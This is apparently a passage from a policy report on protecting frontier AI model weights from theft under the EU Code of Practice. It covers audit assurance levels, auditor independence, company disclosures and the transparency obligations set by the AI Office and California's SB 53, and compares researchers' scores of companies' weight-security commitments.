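| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system, some documents, interviews with key staff | Whether written policies have glaring gaps | $300,000–600,000 | Already in use |
| AAL-2 | Months; samples of logs, incident records, interviews with security and other staff | Whether the controls in the sample work as described | $1 million or more | By mid-2026 |
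| AAL-3 | Years; any system, process or relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | Whether controls work across the company and keep working | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, tests of hardware | Whether the company is hiding copies, weak systems or a known theft | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

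The dates are forecasts made in January 2026, and the ones for the top two levels depended on large investments starting soon after. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

That minimum would do very little for the security of weights. An AAL-1 auditor spends much of the time questioning a model, which can reveal whether the model helps with cyber-attacks but not who can copy its files. The auditor also takes most of the company's statements on trust. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level.

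AAL-2 is the lowest level that would add much to a SOC 2 report. Its auditors could interview security staff about how they make decisions in practice, read about past incidents, and choose what to examine, so a company could not keep its training cluster out of the audit. They would still assume that the parts they sampled were representative and that nobody was deceiving them.

AAL-3 auditors would directly verify all the important security procedures. For example, Alder's auditors could compare its registry of copies every day with what is on its servers. They would still depend on the monitoring equipment working as intended. AAL-4 would test that equipment too, with several independent teams and rewards for employees who report a theft. Brundage and colleagues say that even then, auditors would find it very hard to rule out small acts such as removing weights on a USB stick.

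### Cost, leaks and a shortage of auditors

Cost is probably the weakest objection to audits for the richest developers, who can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model. It matters more for smaller companies and for any developer whose competitors avoid the expense. Brundage and colleagues expect automation and reusable tools to make audits cheaper, although companies may need to spend the savings on more thorough checks as the risks grow. They suggest cheaper audits where a mistake would do less harm, and they want every frontier developer to take part so that careful ones do not fall behind their competitors.

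The danger of leaks is more serious, because a list of the weak points in a developer's defences would be very useful to a thief. The paper responds that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, pass background checks, and sign confidentiality agreements with penalties. A company could also divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything.

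These precautions reduce the risk but do not remove it, because an auditor who knows the defences is a kind of insider. But auditors of weight security rarely need the weights, an advantage the proposal does not stress. Alder's auditors could test its storage with a dummy file and check its approvals from logs. They would learn where the defences are weak but would not get a copy of the weights. Audits of a model's behaviour are harder in this respect because they may require access to the model's internal workings.

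Auditors are scarce because few people understand both frontier AI and auditing, and many of those who do own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor without such shares coordinate specialists from several firms. They also propose training academics, creating an accreditation scheme, and protecting good-faith auditors from lawsuits they could not afford.

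Security is the easiest part of the audit to staff because experienced penetration testers already exist. They may know less about risks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data, so the proposal would let the lead auditor see their findings and look for gaps. A company could therefore have independent testers attack its weight storage now, before the rest of the auditing profession develops.

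More auditors would not be enough if they depended on the companies they audit. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm a strong reason to please Enron. Companies also normally choose and pay their own auditors for ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Brundage and colleagues propose limiting how much of an auditor's income can come from one client and banning payment that depends on the result. They also want progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't make them directly dependent on the companies they audit.

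## What outsiders can see and how they have scored it

Few auditors yet have full access to a developer's systems, so almost everyone who judges the security of model weights relies on what the developer writes about itself. The AI Office receives much more of this material than the public does.

### What the AI Office receives

Under Measure 7.3 of the Code, a signatory's Model Report must set out the Security Goal and all the measures for meeting it, and justify any substitutes. Under Measure 7.7, the signatory may redact only what national security law requires, so it cannot withhold details on the grounds that they are commercially sensitive.

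Samwald and colleagues ask companies to be more open about safety than about security. A company has to describe the limitations of its filters and refusals, but the matching list for security doesn't include limitations. Alder, the invented developer from earlier sections, would have to explain how its measures stop organised criminals, but would not have to disclose which of its data centres is the weakest.

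The Office may also learn late how a model is secured. The Model Report is due when the model goes on the market, but a company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim version must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, but it need not contain the Security Goal or the list of measures. Alder could therefore launch a model and describe its security three weeks later, by which time the weights would have existed for months. Until then, the Office would have only the high-level description in Alder's safety framework.

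After launch, a signatory must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. But security can get worse while a model stays the same, for example when the signatory copies the weights to a new data centre. The signatory must also update the report if it has reason to believe its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, but this depends on the signatory noticing the problem.

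Measure 7.4 also requires the company to give the Office any available reports by outside security reviewers, but only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. A strict contract with a testing firm could therefore keep the findings from the Office. If no outsider tested a model's dangerous capabilities, the company must explain why, but it doesn't have to explain why no outsider reviewed its security.

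The Office can fill some of these gaps by demanding documents under the AI Act, but outsiders learn little from this because the answers are confidential. When Commissioner Virkkunen spoke about weight security in August 2026, she described the Commission's questions but not the companies' replies.

### What the public receives

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their defences or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

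The summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the security measures. This requirement does not mention the Security Goal, so a company can publish its measures without naming the attackers they are meant to stop. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which summarises the company's framework rather than a Model Report, also does not name the attackers its measures are meant to stop.

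Outside experts who read a published summary of a company's weight security may notice a problem that the AI Office's small safety staff misses. This is a reason for companies to publish a summary even though the Office can check the details in private.

California's transparency law, SB 53, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to publish the framework itself and describe in it how they secure unreleased weights, although they may redact details for security reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a document for this law, so some of what Europeans can read about weight security may be public because of it.

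The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the public frameworks of nine developers as of 3 June 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had revised theirs that spring, while xAI's dated from August 2025. Mistral has signed the Code but had no public framework. Given the conditions in Measure 10.2, this is not necessarily a breach, but it means outsiders have no framework to check for which attackers Mistral defends against.

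Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework is more specific about RAND's security levels than the previous version. Google now states that its references to these levels mean RAND's goals and principles, not the lists of measures. It recommends "SL2+" for models that reach Google's critical levels for weapons, cyber-attack or harmful manipulation, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that automate it.

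This makes the framework easier to compare with the Code. Unless the plus sign means much stronger security, Google's recommendation for a model that could help people build weapons is lower than SL3, the minimum in the Code's third draft. Google's recommendation is close to what Anthropic recommends to the industry for models that can help with known weapons.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, revised in March 2026, applies mainly to models released to customers. Anthropic was still developing separate processes for some internal uses. The Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, but readers cannot learn from this framework alone how Anthropic protects a model that only its own staff use.

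### How researchers have scored the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in the companies' own documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team then settled disagreements.

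Three of the indicators cover model weights: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero, and no company met all three indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, meeting two each (66.7%). Only Anthropic had disclosed an insider threat programme, while OpenAI and Microsoft had described secure research environments and access controls.

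Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only 17% fits their other figures. With 16 companies and three indicators, there are 48 possible points, and 22.9% would be 11 of them. But only five companies scored any points, and none scored more than two, so the total cannot be above 10. An average of 17% corresponds to 8 points, with two each for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and one each for Google and Amazon.

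Even the correct average makes frontier developers look worse than they were, because it includes companies that had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment suits some signatories poorly. The six companies in this comparison (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) averaged 8 out of 18 points, or 44%.

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, examined what companies' safety frameworks commit them to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0 to 100%. They expected low scores because they took the criteria from industries with a long history of managing dangerous technology, such as aviation and nuclear power. The median across all criteria was 18%.

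They call protecting weights from theft "containment" and score it with two sets of criteria. One covers the target, meaning how secure the weights must be once a model reaches a given capability. The other covers the measures for reaching that target, including any proof that the measures are good enough.

Amazon scored highest on security measures, at 74%, for a description that fills nearly three pages. Microsoft had 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10% and xAI zero. Amazon also led on proof, at 50%, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its measures. No company scored above 25% for having outsiders verify that its measures were sufficient.

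The results for targets were very different. Google DeepMind and Meta scored 75% for stating in words how secure the weights must be, while OpenAI scored only 10%. G42, a United Arab Emirates company, came first with 90%, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

The Future of Life Institute does not score weight security separately. Seven experts graded the nine developers in six areas, one of which was safety frameworks. The Institute printed the text of Commitment 6 beside its summaries of the frameworks as background, and the experts could decide how much it should count. For their frameworks as a whole, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C−, xAI a D and Mistral an F.

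The Institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting weights because they rarely disclose it. Mistral's F therefore reflects a missing framework and is not evidence that its weights are easy to steal.

### Why the scores differ

The next table shows the scores from the White House study beside those from SaferAI. A dash means the researchers did not assess the company or did not single out its score. Neither study scored Mistral.

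| Company | Promises to the White House: weight security | Safety framework: security measures | Safety framework: security target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33% | 74% | — |
| Microsoft | 67% | 49% | — |
| Anthropic | 67% | 40% | — |
| OpenAI | 67% | 40% | 10% |
| Google | 33% | — | 75% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| xAI | — | 0% | — |

Amazon's rise is probably because it published its framework in February 2025, after the White House study had stopped collecting evidence. Anthropic's 40% is also out of date, because it is for version 2.2 of the company's policy, which still had a list of attackers. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so other scores may also have changed.

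The scores also depend on which documents each assessment used. Wang and colleagues accepted any document a company had published about itself, while Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. None of the three assessments uses OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, whose headings follow Appendix 4.

Meta's two scores come from the same framework. Meta states, for example, that only a small number of experts may have access to a model at its highest risk level, but it describes few of the measures that would enforce this limit. Such a target resembles the Security Goal in Measure 6.1, while the enforcement measures correspond to Measure 6.2 and Appendix 4. A company can therefore do well on one part of Commitment 6 and badly on the other, and averaging the two scores would hide the difference.

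Careful readers can also disagree about the same text. The earlier grades of "vague" for OpenAI's April 2025 framework follow the Future of Life Institute, which found only illustrative examples of security controls in it. Stelling and colleagues found that the framework described in detail the measures required for models with "High" capability, but not for those at the "Critical" level above it. On their reading, several of these grades would rise to "partial".

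In the White House study, the two scorers initially agreed on 363 of 480 decisions (75.6%) and disagreed on the other 117. That is clearly better than chance, since they would have agreed about half the time if each had awarded points at random at the final scores' rate of 53% (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50).

Weight security has only three indicators, so changing the decision on one of them moves a company's score by 33 percentage points. Google and OpenAI differ by that amount in the first column of the table.

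### One objective, two companies and two readers

The third objective in Appendix 4.2, on protecting weights in transit and at rest through encryption, shows how a grade comes about.

Stelling and colleagues quote Amazon and xAI. Amazon names AES-256 GCM, a widely used encryption method, and a key management service certified to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US standard for the hardware and software that protect keys. Level 3 requires defences against physical tampering. xAI states that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards".

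| | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | Match | Vague |
| Second reader | Partial | Silent |

The first reader compares Amazon's wording with the listed measure. Amazon encrypts with 256-bit keys, as the Code specifies. It keeps the keys in a central service that uses tamper-resistant hardware instead of on a chip in each machine, which is a reasonable substitute. An auditor could check both points, so the reader scores Amazon as a match. xAI's statement about security is vague because nobody could check it without knowing which standards xAI considers appropriate.

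The second reader notices that Amazon names tools but doesn't say which files they protect. Amazon sells encryption to its cloud customers, so a description of the service doesn't show that Amazon's own researchers use it for every checkpoint. This reader would give a match only for a commitment to encrypt every copy of the weights, both in storage and in transit, and a partial grade otherwise.

The second reader points out that the objective is about access to weights, while xAI's sentence mentions neither weights nor encryption. On this reading, a general remark about information security does not address the objective, so xAI counts as silent. SaferAI's score of zero for xAI's security measures fits this stricter reading.

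Both readers' grades are reasonable, because the first asks whether the wording is specific enough to check and the second asks whether it is about the right thing. Both put Amazon ahead of xAI, so the ranking is more reliable than the grades. But on a yes-or-no scale, Amazon could get the full point from one reader and nothing from the other.

Agreeing on a rule in advance would settle most such cases. For example, readers could count a statement only if it refers to model weights. OpenAI's match on encryption would still count, because OpenAI's statement is about weights, but the first reader's match for Amazon might not.

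### What a public score cannot show

An outsider might want to know, for example, whether a developer has promised to encrypt every copy of its model weights, whether it keeps that promise, and whether the encryption would stop a thief.

| Question | What the public can use | What the AI Office can add |
|---|---|---|
| Did Alder promise it? | The published framework | The unredacted framework and the Model Report |
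| Does Alder do it? | Alder's word, audit certificates, whistleblowers | A fuller description, and internal documents on demand |
| Would it stop a thief? | News of a theft, which would suggest that it did not | Results of tests, if Alder has any |

Scores based on public text measure only what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company with strong security and sparse documents can score lower than one with weaker security and clearer documents. Companies also sometimes break their commitments. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

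The scores do not measure quality either. A company can earn points for promising outside audits even if the auditors it hires know too little or depend on it for their income.

A low score can be just as misleading. In the White House study, a zero means the researchers did not find enough published evidence. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, and not the one on weight security. Some may have kept their promise about weights without publishing evidence of it.

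The third question is the hardest. A confirmed theft would show that a company's defences had failed at least once, but the absence of any known theft is much weaker evidence that they work. Copying leaves the original files in place, so the company may never notice it.

SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep the promises they publish, because a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines may also encourage vague promises, since it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to provide only "appropriate" security.

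### Does detail help attackers?

Companies have a serious argument for saying little about their security. A thief who knows which monitoring software Alder uses can look for flaws in it or attack the firm that supplies it. Facts that are harmless on their own, such as a supplier's name, a data centre's location and a job advertisement for a certain kind of engineer, could also together reveal much of a company's defences.

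Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could undermine security, but they point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators for weight security. They conclude that other companies could probably disclose more without making their weights less safe. (This pattern does not hold for the whole study, since no company met one of the other 27 indicators.)

The finding is useful but fairly weak evidence that these disclosures are harmless. It shows only that companies with good reasons to protect their weights considered them safe enough. No company met all three indicators, so nobody had tested the effect of disclosing everything at once. The indicators are also very general. Knowing that Anthropic has an insider threat programme is of almost no use to a thief, but it doesn't inform the public much either.

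Amazon's framework is stronger evidence. It gives details as specific as the encryption method, and Amazon has more to lose than most companies if publishing them helps attackers, because many other businesses keep their data on its servers.

Whether a detail is safe to publish depends mostly on whether the measure still works once an attacker knows about it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Good encryption meets this standard, so Amazon can name its method. A rule that two people must approve each request for the weights also still works once published, because a thief who knows the rule still needs the second person's approval.

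Other security measures work only if thieves don't know the details. A thief who knows the name of a decoy file can avoid it, and one who knows that an alarm goes off when someone moves 50 gigabytes in an hour can stay below that limit. Companies should keep such details secret, as Measure 10.2 allows.

Disclosure also carries a risk, mainly for companies with weak security, because a fair public comparison would help thieves find the easiest target. If the stronger companies publish, staying silent will not hide a company's weakness for long, because readers will start to assume it has something to hide. This puts useful pressure on weak companies to improve, but their weights are at greater risk until they do. Such a company should tell the AI Office about the weakness immediately and the public after fixing it.

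### What companies could publish at little risk

Most of the information an outsider needs to compare developers' commitments with the Code would fit on one page, and they have already published something similar for nearly every item.

| Information | What readers could learn from it | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers a company aims to stop | Whether its goal covers organised criminals, all insiders and states | Anthropic's list from 2025 |
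| The RAND level it claims, as a goal or as a list of measures | Whether two companies aim equally high | Google's levels for each critical capability |
| The models and sites covered | Whether the promise extends to training clusters and rented servers | Anthropic's statement that its protections extend to clouds |
| The date, reviewer and scope of the last outside review | Whether the review is recent, independent and relevant to weights | OpenAI's naming of SpecterOps in 2025 |
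| Any listed measures it has replaced, and with what kind of measure | Whether it has rejected a measure or merely not mentioned it | Amazon's description of where it keeps its keys |
| Which measures are in place and which are planned | Whether a promise describes the present | Anthropic's roadmap |

The first item carries some risk, because readers of a list of attackers can also see who is missing from it. The strongest states would learn little, since they can probably judge for themselves whether they could break into a company. An employee would learn more from reading that the company does not aim to stop people with access to the weights, which is another reason not to exclude those employees from the list.

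Naming a reviewer could make it a target, since its files describe the company's weak points. The company could delay naming the reviewer until the reviewer has deleted or locked away its notes. The company need not publish the findings, but it should say whether the testers tried to take model weights. Otherwise, outsiders couldn't tell such a test from a review of the company's website.

Replaced measures need the most careful wording. Alder could write that it keeps its encryption keys in central hardware modules instead of on a chip in each server, without naming the manufacturer or the location. Measure 7.3 already requires Alder to justify the change to the AI Office, so it could write the public version in a few minutes.

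A common format would make these statements much easier to compare. The Code's transparency chapter already includes a standard form for documenting models. The European Commission reports that signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could agree on a similar form for security, with a space for each of the 25 objectives and the option to write "withheld for security reasons". Readers could then distinguish a company that is keeping a measure secret from one that has never addressed the objective.
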